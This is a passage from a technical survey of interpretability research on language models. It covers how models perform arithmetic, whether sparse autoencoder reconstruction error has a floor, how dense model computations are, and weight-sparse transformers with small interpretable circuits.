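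Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, compared bare equations, word problems and Python code in three Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They ranked neurons by importance separately for each format. The lists overlapped most when they included the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer, so the formats share a core of important neurons. For problems that a model solved in one format but not in another, the researchers copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run to the failed one. This corrected over 97% of the addition and subtraction failures.

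Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from how active the neurons are, not from separate circuits. The transfer is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the researchers copied activations at the last token, from the layers where the answer emerges, and so may have copied the answer itself. The result still shows that the model can turn these activations into the correct number in both formats.

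### Longer numbers

Most of this evidence concerns numbers that fit into a single token. Some models, such as Gemma 2 9B, use one token per digit. Such a model writes the first digit of the answer before the others, although this digit can depend on the last digits of the numbers being added. For example, 5555 + 4444 is 9999, but 5555 + 4445 is 10000. A rough estimate can't distinguish these sums, so the model has to compute whether there is a carry.

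Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, found a different method in a one-layer transformer they trained to add long numbers. The model processed the digits in parallel and used different algorithms for different positions. It was trained only on addition, so it is weak evidence about how large language models add. Nikankin and colleagues expect that models with one token per digit might use methods other than the heuristics they found.

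### One mechanism at two levels

The accounts partly overlap. A heuristic for even results is a wave with a period of 2, and one for a range of results consists mostly of long waves. In Haiku, the path for the last digit corresponds to the short waves, and the path for the rough size to the long ones. Kantamneni and Tegmark also found that the inputs to GPT-J's most important neurons were periodic in the two numbers and their sum, mostly with the same periods as the helix.

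Some of this agreement is inevitable, because any pattern over a finite range of numbers can be written as a sum of enough waves. The waves explain something only if a few periods are enough. Some neurons don't fit the usual periods. One in Llama3-8B promotes multiples of 8, such as 192 and 384, in subtraction. Haiku has latents for numbers that begin with certain digits, and such numbers don't occur at regular intervals. Nikankin and colleagues therefore regard the waves as only part of the mechanism. The helix may explain most of how models add two numbers below 100, but much less of how they handle other operations and larger numbers.

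Each account also leaves a different share of the model's behaviour unexplained. In Llama3-8B, the attention heads that Nikankin and colleagues selected, together with all the MLPs, scored 0.96 on a scale where 1 matches the full model. The scale compares the correct answer's score with the highest score of any token, rather than counting correct answers, so any value below 1 means that a wrong token scored highest on some problems.

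Kantamneni and Tegmark kept only 1% of GPT-J's neurons, and the model still solved 80% of the problems. When they replaced the inputs to these neurons with values from their formula, the model kept about three quarters of that performance, which would be roughly 60% of the problems. The trace of 36 + 59 has no comparable figure because it covers only one problem.

### Is a long list an explanation?

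A table of every sum of two numbers from 0 to 300 would have 90,601 entries. A list of 3,200 neurons is much shorter, and five kinds of heuristic describe most of it. The list also led to successful predictions about which neurons to remove. It explains why the model can add numbers it has never seen together.

The answer to a particular problem depends on the exact strength of every neuron, as the comparison of correct and incorrect answers showed, so the list alone does not determine it. A description that includes all these strengths is not much simpler than the weights. The helix needs far fewer numbers but produces fewer correct answers. Which description is better therefore depends on whether one wants to know how the model adds in general or why it made a particular mistake.

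Sparse dictionaries can represent the individual heuristics, as the trace in Haiku shows, but the usual test of removing one latent at a time can miss a computation made of many small heuristics. Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional Execution Manifolds in Transformer Learning Dynamics*, trained small transformers to add several marked numbers and take the remainder. Three to five of the several hundred latents in a sparse autoencoder tracked properties such as how many numbers were marked. Removing them barely changed the accuracy, and Xu concludes that sparse latents do not capture the addition itself. But the result would be the same if many latents each contributed a little to the sum. Removing larger and larger groups of latents, chosen for their effect on the answer, would help distinguish these explanations.

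## Whether reconstruction error has a floor

Larger dictionaries reconstruct a model's activations better, but each increase in size helps less than the one before. In dictionaries for GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 8B with 32 active latents per token, the error seems to level off with a fifth to a quarter of the variance unexplained. If this were a true limit, no increase in size would let a dictionary completely describe the activations, but nobody has shown that it is one. The estimates extrapolate from a limited range of sizes, and too little training can make the error level off early.

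### A scaling law with a constant

Gao and colleagues trained dictionaries of many sizes on GPT-4 activations and described their error with a formula. Here n is the number of latents, k is the number active per token, and L is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The last term, called the irreducible loss, does not depend on the size of the dictionary. For k = 32, the formula simplifies to

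L = 1.49 n^(−0.163) + 0.20

The table shows the result for different dictionary sizes. The last row is an extrapolation, since the largest dictionary in the study had 16 million latents.

| Latents | Part that shrinks | Constant | Total FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| 131,072 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 1 million | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 16.8 million | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 1.1 billion | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

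Each doubling reduces the shrinking part of the error by about 11%, but this part makes up less and less of the total. Allowing more active latents lowers the constant part only slowly, to 0.18 for k = 128. The formula no longer applies when k approaches the number of dimensions.

Gao and colleagues did not expect a constant, since an infinitely wide dictionary could give every activation its own latent. The constant therefore describes only the level the error seems to approach at the sizes they trained, not a limit on all possible dictionaries.

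"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" suggests that activations contain components with different amounts of structure, perhaps including pure noise. For dictionaries trained on random Gaussian data with 768 dimensions, each doubling in dictionary size reduced the error by only about 3%, compared with 16% for activations from GPT-2 small, which have the same number of dimensions. A mixture of the two could look as if it had a floor. For example, if 0.8 of the error falls at the faster rate and 0.2 at the slower one, the two parts are 0.13 and 0.15 after a thousandfold increase in dictionary size, and 0.02 and 0.12 after another. The total falls ever more slowly, although neither part has a floor.

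In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) compared a formula for reconstruction error that includes a constant floor with three alternatives, including a sum of two shrinking terms. They used the public Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2, which come in enough sizes for this comparison at only six layers. The formula with a constant gave the best balance of fit and simplicity at five of them. Including a constant also makes the rest of the error seem to fall faster. At three layers of Gemma 2 2B, the exponent was between 0.12 and 0.23 without a constant and between 0.38 and 0.40 with one.

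### Predicting the error from the activation

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) examined what the error consists of, which a formula for the total error does not show. They used public dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. They collected about 247,000 activations, fitted two regressions on 150,000 of them and tested the regressions on the rest.

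One regression predicts the size of the error from the activation x, using a single direction a:

a · x ≈ ‖x − x̂‖²

It explained 70–95% of the variance in the squared length of the error, although it worked less well in the first and last few layers. Simpler predictors, such as the length of the activation or the model's loss on the token, did much worse.

Missing features would explain why a dot product with the activation can predict the squared length of the error. Suppose a dictionary has no latents for two features with perpendicular directions y₁ and y₂, which always have strengths 2 and 3 when they are present. If both are present, the error is 2y₁ + 3y₂, and its squared length is 4 + 9 = 13. The dot product of the direction a = 2y₁ + 3y₂ with this missing part of the activation is also 13. If only the second feature is present, the squared length and the dot product are both 9. Real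 features overlap and vary in strength, so the prediction is only approximate.

The other regression predicts the whole error vector with a matrix B:

B x ≈ x − x̂

It explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, and typically about half. The share was lower for larger dictionaries and for those with more active latents. Gemma Scope's reconstructions were about 10% too short, which may explain part of this result, because shortening a reconstruction adds error in the direction of the activation. But the predicted error had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the activation, so B must also capture something else.

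Engels and colleagues call Bx the linear error and the rest of the error vector the nonlinear error. The names describe how the error relates to the activation, so nonlinear error is not evidence that the model uses nonlinear features.

### The part that stays constant

The nonlinear FVU is the share of the activation's variance that remains unexplained after adding the linear error to the reconstruction. It is roughly

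nonlinear FVU ≈ FVU × (1 − R²)

where R² is the share of the error that the matrix predicts. For example, a dictionary with an FVU of 0.30 and an R² of 0.50 has a nonlinear FVU of 0.15. If a larger dictionary has an FVU of 0.22 and an R² of 0.32, its nonlinear FVU is still 0.15, so all of the improvement came from the linear error.

Engels and colleagues found that in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the nonlinear FVU at a fixed L0 was roughly constant across dictionary sizes, but fell when more latents were active. In four other layers, nearer the beginning or end of the models, it also fell somewhat as dictionaries grew, though there were too few dictionaries to be sure.

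In layer 20, the tokens that a small dictionary reconstructed badly were mostly the same ones that larger dictionaries reconstructed badly, and the nonlinear error on each token hardly changed with dictionary size.

To explain these results, Engels and colleagues divide the error into three sources:

error = missing features + dense component + mistakes in learned features

The researchers suggest that the linear error consists mostly of missing features and the dense component, which is anything in the activation that a few directions cannot represent, such as noise. They suggest that the nonlinear error comes mostly from the dictionary getting a learned feature's direction or strength slightly wrong.

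If so, the constant nonlinear error is mainly a property of sparse autoencoders, and evidence of dense structure in the model should appear in the linear error. The researchers' extrapolation of the total error for layer 20 provides some evidence of this kind. The extrapolated error levelled off above the nonlinear error, which implies that some linear error would remain even in very large dictionaries.

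They tested this interpretation on artificial activations made from a dictionary's reconstructions, for which they knew every feature. They added noise to these activations to imitate a dense component, and to the dictionary's reconstructions of them to imitate its mistakes. Their estimates of the two sources correlated with the added noise at 0.98 and 0.90. But the method failed on sums of random vectors, even without noise, so it relies on real features being arranged much like the dictionary's latents.

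### How the two parts differ

Engels and colleagues also trained new sparse autoencoders on the linear and nonlinear parts of the error separately. They used the error from a dictionary with 16,000 latents, for which the two parts were about equally large. The autoencoder trained on the nonlinear error left 59% of that error's variance unexplained, while the one trained on the linear error left 54%. The latents for the nonlinear error were also about 5 percentage points less interpretable in an automatic test. These differences are consistent with the nonlinear error containing fewer missing features. But they are small, and with 54% of its variance unexplained, much of the linear error is also hard to describe sparsely.

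The nonlinear error still affects the model's performance. When the researchers added either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error back to the reconstruction, the model's loss fell roughly in proportion to the size of that part. The linear part may have helped slightly more than its size would suggest.

Mistakes in learned features could come from a weak encoder, which has to choose the active latents in a single step. Gradient pursuit is a slower method that searches for a good combination of the same number of latents. Replacing the encoder with it, while keeping the dictionary's directions, reduced the total FVU by 3–5% but hardly changed the nonlinear part. A weak encoder therefore explains little of the error, at least with these directions. The remaining possibilities are that the directions are wrong or that so few latents cannot represent the activation more accurately.

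The dictionaries' reconstructions of the previous layer's residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output each predicted 4–14% of the nonlinear error in layer 20 and 6–10% of the total error.

### Rare features and curved features

A dictionary might be too small to represent all of a model's features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) model this case in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, assuming that each feature needs one latent and that the i-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α). The best dictionary with N latents then represents the N most common features, and the error from the rest is proportional to N^−α. Rare features can therefore explain why the error falls slowly, but not why it would stop falling.

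Some features lie on a curve and need more than one latent, such as the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which took ten. Michaud and colleagues treat training as a problem of dividing N latents among all features to minimise

Σ pᵢ Lᵢ(nᵢ)

where pᵢ is the frequency of feature i and Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the loss on it with nᵢ latents. If further latents keep reducing the loss on a common curved feature, adding them there may pay off more than learning a rare new feature.

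The outcome depends on how fast the loss on a curved feature falls. Suppose it falls in proportion to n^−β. The number of features the dictionary finds then grows in proportion to its size N if β is larger than α, but only in proportion to N^((1+β)/(1+α)) if β is smaller. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, ten times as many latents would find only about five times as many features. In one simulation with a single curved feature, a dictionary with 100 million latents found only 3 million features, because nearly all its latents went to the curved one. In such cases, the total loss would fall so slowly that it could easily look constant.

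It is unclear whether real dictionaries behave this way. When the researchers trained sparse autoencoders on points on the surface of a sphere, those for higher-dimensional spheres kept improving up to at least 10,000 latents. But when the points also varied in distance from the centre, as they would for a feature that varies in strength, the autoencoders stopped improving at about two latents per dimension, probably pairs pointing in opposite directions.

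Latents that divide a curve into very fine pieces should have close neighbours, but few latents did in dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. In the dictionary examined more closely, the nearest neighbours of the most closely matched latents were never active, so these pairs could not be covering a curve. Larger dictionaries also did not divide Claude's representation of character count into much finer pieces. Curved features that absorb most of a dictionary therefore seem possible but unlikely.

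### Curvature and dimension

Curved features could also raise the error without taking up many latents. Zaher and colleagues studied 844 Gemma Scope dictionaries covering all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each layer, they estimated the activations' curvature and intrinsic dimension, which is the number of directions in which an activation can vary locally. Among the six layers where they could fit a constant, the constant was higher in layers with higher dimension and curvature.

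Their explanation is that k active latents can only reach points in a flat space with at most k dimensions. A curved surface with d dimensions touches such a space at one point and then bends away from it. Representing the curvature as well can take up to d + d(d + 1)/2 directions. The intrinsic dimension at the six layers was about 15 to 26, so this maximum is at least 135, far more than the 50 active latents in their comparison.

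In language models, dimension and curvature tend to rise together, so Zaher and colleagues varied them separately in 150 artificial datasets. Dimension alone explained 82% of the differences in how fast the error fell as dictionaries grew, and curvature explained 9%. Curvature alone explained 51% of the differences in the error that remained with the largest dictionaries, and dimension explained 23%. Dictionaries reconstructed flat datasets almost perfectly.

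This suggests that curvature contributes to high error at practical sizes, but the largest of these dictionaries had only 4,096 latents. Curvature also cannot create an absolute floor, because a dictionary with a latent for every point on the surface would have no error. Zaher and colleagues conclude only that larger dictionaries reduce this error slowly over the sizes researchers can train.

### Too little training or too many topics

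The error can also seem to level off because a dictionary has not finished training. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) trained dictionaries with an average of 32 active latents on layer 15 of Llama-3.1 8B. The table shows the lowest percentage of variance left unexplained for each dictionary size and amount of training.

| Latents | 128 million tokens | 640 million tokens | 1.28 billion tokens |
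|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 36.1 | 34.8 | 34.7 |
| 32,000 | 33.9 | 32.0 | 31.9 |
| 64,000 | 33.5 | 30.1 | 29.7 |
| 128,000 | 32.7 | 28.9 | 28.0 |

With the least training, increasing the number of latents from 32,000 to 128,000 reduced the error by only 1.2 points, which looks like a floor at about 32%. With ten times as much training, the same increase reduced it by 3.9 points. The researchers' formula, which accounts for both size and training, still has a constant, but a lower one of 24%.

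This problem also affects the evidence from Gemma Scope. Zaher and colleagues acknowledge that its largest dictionaries received too little extra training for their size and are the furthest from convergence. Some of the flattening at these sizes may therefore disappear with more training.

Repeating the same data helps only up to a point, because a dictionary cannot learn a feature that never occurs in the data. If a feature is present on one token in 10 million, a random sample of 8 million tokens has a 45% chance of not containing it, however often training repeats the sample. Still, the dictionary with 128,000 latents did almost as well with 160 million different activations, each used eight times, as with 1.28 billion different ones.

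The 24% limit also applies only to dictionaries with 32 active latents. A JumpReLU dictionary for the same layer, with only 32,000 latents but about 100 of them active per token, left 23.7% unexplained.

Covering fewer topics also makes the task easier. In *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby trained dictionaries for Gemma 2 on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. These dictionaries explained 15–20% more variance than Gemma Scope dictionaries at the same L0 and raised the model's loss by less. The regressions could also predict less of the remaining error from the activation.

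This suggests that features missing from general dictionaries account for a substantial part of their error on specialised text. The nonlinear part of the error was harder to remove and made up a larger share of the error that remained. Part of the gain may come from the data's uniform format, since most examples were multiple-choice questions. Text on a narrow topic is not always easier to reconstruct than general text. Koriagin and colleagues' dictionaries with 32,000 latents left 33% of the variance unexplained on mathematical text and 28% on Python code, compared with 32% on general web text.

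### Effects on the model's loss

These estimates concern variance at a fixed L0. A floor in reconstruction error would matter less if the part the reconstruction misses had little effect on the model's predictions. Gao and colleagues found that, at a fixed L0, the increase in the model's loss followed a power law in the reconstruction error as they varied the dictionary's size. A floor in the error would therefore suggest a floor in the loss, if the relationship holds beyond the sizes they tested.

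But the two measures can also diverge. In GPT-2 small, massive activations make the first token the easiest to reconstruct relative to its variance, yet replacing its activation with the reconstruction raised the loss more than at other positions. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang et al., 2026) compared dictionaries for Qwen3-1.7B with target L0 values of 80 and 160. Using more active latents hardly changed the variance explained but generally made the increase in the model's loss smaller. Massive activations may also explain this result, if they dominate the variance as they do in Qwen-2.5-7B.

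The direction of an error matters as well as its size. Wes Gurnee, cited by Engels and colleagues, found that reconstruction errors raised the loss more than random changes of the same size. Later studies found no such gap when the random changes pointed along the difference between two real activations. Reconstruction errors therefore seem to lie in directions that the model normally uses, so they are unlikely to be harmless noise.

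### Low error without understanding

Even a perfect reconstruction does not determine which latents are right, so whether people can understand a model from its dictionary is a separate question from how low the reconstruction error can go. For example, the first principal component can be split among latents in many ways. Delisle and Tan also prove that two TopK dictionaries can both exactly reconstruct activations along a single direction even when the active latents in one are almost perpendicular to those in the other. The two dictionaries' explanations would then have almost nothing in common.

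Larger dictionaries tend to have better features. Gao and colleagues found that they were generally better at recovering known properties of text, and that their latents had more specific effects on the model's output. Using more active latents reduced the error and improved the recovery of known properties, as long as the number of active latents stayed well below the number of dimensions, but it made individual latents harder to explain with simple token patterns.

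Better reconstruction can also come with worse features. In Koriagin and colleagues' dictionaries with 32,000 and 64,000 latents, more varied training data reduced the error but increased feature absorption, in which a specific latent takes over some of the cases that a more general latent should cover. For example, a latent for words beginning with S might stay off for "snake" because another latent already represents that word. The reconstruction is still accurate, but anyone relying on the general latent's label will be wrong about when it is active.

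## Always-present variables and computation that does not decompose

Two easily confused properties of language models cause problems for sparse dictionaries. Some variables have a value at every token, so the latents that represent them are active almost everywhere. Some computations need so many parts that no short list explains the result. An always-present variable can still be simple to describe, such as the number of characters since the last line break. In contrast, when Llama3-8B subtracts 68 from 226, hundreds of neurons contribute to the answer, even though most of them respond only to certain problems. Counting dense latents therefore does not show how many parts a computation needs, because activation density measures only how often a latent is active.

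### Frequency and number of parts

The table sorts some examples by how often their parts are active and how many parts a typical input needs.

| | Few parts per input | Many parts per input |
|---|---|---|
| Active on many tokens | Position, output entropy, attention sinks, binding IDs | Possibly the small adjustments that complete an ordinary prediction |
| Active on few tokens | Arabic script | Arithmetic |

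Position and output entropy are the clearest cases of frequent but simple signals, since a few directions can represent each. Massive activations occur on only a few tokens, but attention sinks belong in the top row because heads attend to them from most tokens. Binding IDs need few dimensions and are used at every name and attribute. They would move to the bottom row in a dictionary with a separate latent for each combination of word and role.

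Arithmetic could also move to a different place in the table, because the helix describes it with far fewer parts than the list of heuristics does, though less accurately. An example's place in the table therefore depends partly on which parts one uses to describe it.

### Features with several dimensions

Counting parts requires deciding what counts as one part. GPT-2 small represents the days of the week on a circle, which could be one two-dimensional feature or two one-dimensional features that occur together. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, propose a test. Let f be the feature's vector of values. Rotate and shift f, then split its coordinates into two groups, a and b. The feature is reducible if some rotation makes at least one of these conditions true:

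- a and b are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be for place names.
- a and b are never active together, as with features for different breeds of dog.

Real data rarely meet either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close a feature comes. The separability index is

S(f) = min I(a; b)

where I is the mutual information, the number of bits that one group reveals about the other, and the minimum is over all rotations. The mixture index is

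M(f) = max P(|v · f + c| < ε √E[(v · f + c)²])

where the maximum is over all directions v and constants c, and ε is a small number such as 0.1. It is the largest share of the feature's active tokens on which a single projection is close to zero. An irreducible feature has a high S and a low M.

If the seven days lie on a circle, knowing a day's horizontal coordinate leaves at most two possible values for its vertical coordinate. This is true however the circle is rotated, so S is high. A straight line passes through at most two of seven evenly spaced points on a circle, so M would be 2/7, or 0.29, if all days were equally common. For the real days of the week in GPT-2 small, S was 0.95 bits and M was 0.475. The real points don't form a perfect circle, but the groups of latents for days, months and years were still among the most irreducible in the model.

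Engels and colleagues looked for such groups by clustering sparse autoencoder latents with similar directions. An autoencoder could represent a circle with two latents, one for each axis, but both would be active for most days. Sparsity favours a larger number of latents that each cover part of the circle and point in similar directions. The researchers then rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and applied the two tests.

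Experiments that changed the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B gave evidence that these models use them to calculate with days and months. Feucht and colleagues later found that Llama-3.1-8B does the addition in these calculations on circles that represent ordinary numbers.

The test is less useful for dense subspaces. If two always-present signals form a round Gaussian cloud, a and b are independent under every rotation. The test then correctly classifies the pair as reducible but cannot identify which axes the model uses. The same ambiguity applies to dense latents in sparse dictionaries.

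### Topics and single tokens

Some latents may look dense only because dictionaries work on one token at a time. Being in English or about a casino is a property of a whole passage, but a sparse autoencoder treats each token's activation as a separate example. To represent the language of a 1,000-token English passage, it needs an active latent at every token, whereas a description that recorded only changes in language would need a single entry.

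The sparsity penalty can also make such a latent switch on and off within a passage whose topic stays the same, because activating the latent lowers the loss only on tokens where it reduces the error enough to outweigh the penalty. Someone inspecting it would see a clear theme but a seemingly random pattern of activity.

This argument applies to the context-binding latents in Gemma 2 2B, which stay active over long runs of tokens, but not to output entropy, which can change completely from one token to the next. The argument is also one reason some newer dictionaries take whole stretches of text as input.

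### Ablation curves

To count the parts of a computation, researchers treat the model as a graph whose edges carry vectors from one component to another. The minimal sufficient subgraph for an input is the smallest set of edges that nearly reproduces the model's prediction:

size(ε) = min |E′| / |E| such that D(P, P′) ≤ ε

Here E is the set of all edges and E′ the set that remains, P and P′ are the predictions they give, D is a measure of distance, and ε is the largest acceptable error. A large model has too many subgraphs to test them all, so researchers score the edges by importance, keep the highest-scoring ones, and plot the error against the share of edges kept. Each point on this ablation curve gives only an upper bound on the share of edges needed, because a better search might find a smaller subgraph with the same error.

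The shape of the curve shows how widely the computation is spread across the model's parts. Suppose a score is the sum of 1,000 parts. If ten of them contribute equally and the rest contribute nothing, the error reaches zero once those ten (1% of the parts) are included. If all 1,000 contribute equally, the error falls in a straight line, with half remaining when half the parts are included. With the error scaled to start at 1 and end at 0, the area under the curve is 0.005 in the sparse case and 0.5 in the dense one.

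A computation with many edges can have a short description. For example, a model that counts the words in a text must use information from every word, so the number of edges grows with the length of the text, but "add one for each word" still describes the computation in full.

### Two estimates of computation density

Two 2026 studies by largely the same researchers measured ablation curves and came to opposite conclusions. In *Sparse or Dense?*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) studied 13 models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters on 5,000 fragments of Wikipedia text averaging about 20 words. They scored each edge by the size of the vector it carries. They then worked backwards from the final token's last vector, keeping every connected edge that scored above a fixed threshold. They measured error as half the sum of the absolute differences in token probabilities, which is 0 for identical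 predictions and 1 for predictions with no overlap.

The error fell roughly linearly as the subgraph grew. In OLMo2-7B, subgraphs averaging 30% of the edges were enough to recover the most likely token but reproduced at most the top 20% of the probability. The researchers concluded that language models generally compute densely.

A few months later, in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (2026), Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues changed the search method and this time described the computation as sparse. They divided each edge's score by the total for all edges entering the same node, then repeatedly added the highest-scoring edge available. In ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, about 0.1% of the edges recovered the most likely token, and 1% recovered 40–60% of the probability.

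In OLMo2-7B, which both studies included, the new search needed about 300 times fewer edges than the old one for the most likely token. The change in scoring is probably the main reason. Residual vectors tend to grow from layer to layer, so a fixed threshold favours edges in late layers. With the new scoring, about 80% of the edges in the 0.1% subgraph for Qwen3-14B came from the early and early-middle layers. The straight line in the first study was therefore due to the search at least as much as to the models.

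A model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer has about 5 million edges for a 100-token text, so even 0.1% of them is 5,000 edges, and 1% is 50,000. Once a subgraph reproduces the top 10% of the probability, each further step of the same size multiplies the number of edges needed by roughly the same factor. The added edges come mostly from later layers and increasingly from attention heads, and each makes little difference.

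This long tail is the best candidate for the top right cell of the table, though it may partly be an artifact of the method. The researchers removed edges by setting their vectors to zero, which can give the remaining components inputs that they never receive in normal use. Part of the tail may be needed only to correct for these inputs.

The two studies had similar results on which inputs need more edges. Texts that need many edges in one model tend to need many in another, with average rank correlations of 0.48 in the first study and 0.52 in the second. Predicting rare tokens takes more edges than predicting common ones. In the first study, longer contexts lowered the density in three of five models. These patterns are more convincing than either study's overall conclusion because most of them held when the method changed.

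Uncertain predictions also needed somewhat more edges, with an average correlation of 0.22 between density and output entropy in the second study. The error measure may explain part of this. If the model gives one token a probability of 95%, a subgraph that assigns all its probability to that token has an error of 0.05, but when the model spreads its prediction over many tokens, the subgraph has to get many probabilities right.

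### A different choice of parts

The number of parts also depends on the basis, the set of units researchers use to describe a model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines which parts Llama 3.1 8B needs to match a verb to its subject, as in "The parents are". It compares circuits made of MLP neuron activations with circuits made of the coordinates of the vectors that MLPs add to the residual stream. The neuron circuits were about 100 times smaller, probably because an MLP applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately and not to the coordinates of its output.

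With a more accurate scoring method, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference for the correct verb almost perfectly, and removing them almost eliminated that preference. This set of neurons was about as sparse as circuits made of SAE latents. Testing only the output coordinates would have greatly overestimated how many parts the task needs.

The number is also small because the circuit had to reproduce only the difference between the scores of two verb forms, with the other neurons fixed at their averages. Kervadec and colleagues required a match to the whole predicted distribution, which is much harder to achieve.

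The connections between neurons were also less sparse than the neurons themselves. Arora and colleagues started with the 1,000 most important neurons and needed about 100,000 connections to recover 80% of the model's preference. When they traced how the instruction-tuned version of the model finds the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found 257 neurons and picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Other researchers are trying parameter decomposition, which splits a model's weights instead of its activations.

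### One input or a whole task

A task can involve many parts of a model even when each input involves only a few. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for 1,000 examples of each of six tasks, including addition and science questions. For each example, they kept the 10% of parts with the highest scores. They defined the task's circuit as the parts kept in at least half of the examples.

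When circuits were built from whole attention heads and MLPs, the task's circuit covered a median of 89% of each example's circuit with one scoring method and 78% with another. When they were built from single neurons, it covered only about 4%. But the larger parts were hardly specific to the task. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit, depending on the scoring method. For neurons, the difference was 27 to 29 points. Much like neurons, latents from sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B were specific to a task but rarely recurred across examples.

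In arithmetic, for example, two subtractions with very different results use different range heuristics, so few neurons matter for both. A list of neurons may explain one answer, but predicting the model's behaviour on new problems requires either the list for every problem or a rule that generates the lists.

The result also depends on the scoring method. The circuits of heads and MLPs that the two methods found for the same task shared only 23% of their combined parts, while the circuits that one method found for two different tasks shared 56%. A claim that a behaviour has a particular circuit is therefore weak if only one method supports it.

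### Weight-sparse transformers

Another approach is to train a model whose circuits are small from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this by keeping only the largest weights in each matrix after every training step and setting the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about 1 in 1,000 weights remained, so each neuron had only a few connections. They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark.

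The circuit for each task was the smallest one found that still performed well with everything else fixed at its average. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same pretraining loss. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head then uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

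A second circuit determines whether a list needs one or two closing brackets. At every token, an attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text and writes the result, which represents the nesting depth. Another head compares this value with a threshold. Nesting depth is therefore an always-present variable, yet the circuit in simplified form has only 7 nodes and 4 connections.

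Knowing the circuit also helped the researchers predict errors. The head computes an average, so a long list dilutes the signal and the model leaves out a closing bracket. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

The main drawback of weight-sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of the same ability, both in training and in use. Making a model of a given size sparser improves its interpretability but worsens its predictions. Larger models achieve a better trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. In circuits for harder tasks, concepts were still often spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

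*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, but that this was not true of weights in dense models.

Finding small circuits in a sparse model does not show that a dense model works the same way. To connect the two, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to output the other mark. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect. The dense model therefore has a counterpart to at least one of the sparse model's signals, and changing that counterpart affects its output, but the dense model's circuit for the task could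 be much larger.

### A control with known parts

Models built to be sparse can also be used to test whether interpretability tools find sparse parts when they exist. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on simple children's stories. Each of its MLPs has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active ones contribute at each token. For each of 15 predictions, they looked for the smallest set of neurons that could reproduce it. In 14 cases, 50 neurons or fewer gave the predicted token at least 95% of its normal probability, and the median was 12 neurons.

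They then trained a sparse autoencoder and a transcoder on one of the MLPs, giving each the correct number of total and active latents. These conditions are nearly ideal, because the MLP's output really is a sum of eight known vectors. For each neuron, the researchers compared the vector it writes with the closest latent direction. The average cosine similarity, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.47 for the sparse autoencoder (an angle of 62 degrees) and 0.71 for the transcoder. The autoencoder still reconstructed the output well, with a normalised error of only 0.038, even though its latent directions were largely wrong.

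Korznikov and colleagues also trained a smaller dense MLP to imitate the sparse one. Each neuron in the dense copy mixed about 150 of the original neurons. Someone who examined only the copy's neurons would find them hard to interpret. They might conclude that the computation has no sparse description, even though the original MLP provides one.

### The strong feature hypothesis

Theory also bears on how much of a model we should expect sparse features to explain. Lewis Smith, a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team writing in a personal capacity, examined this question in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). Under the strong hypothesis, everything a model represents is a feature that people can understand, stored as a direction in activation space. The hypothesis combines the linear representation hypothesis with monosemanticity, the idea that each feature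 has a single understandable meaning.

In the discussion of the essay, Smith argues that the two ideas are logically independent. A model could have understandable features in a format more complicated than directions, or it could work mainly with directions that are very hard to understand. Both ideas could also be the wrong way to think about models. Smith agrees that the linear hypothesis is difficult to test on its own but suggests that researchers should give such tests more priority.

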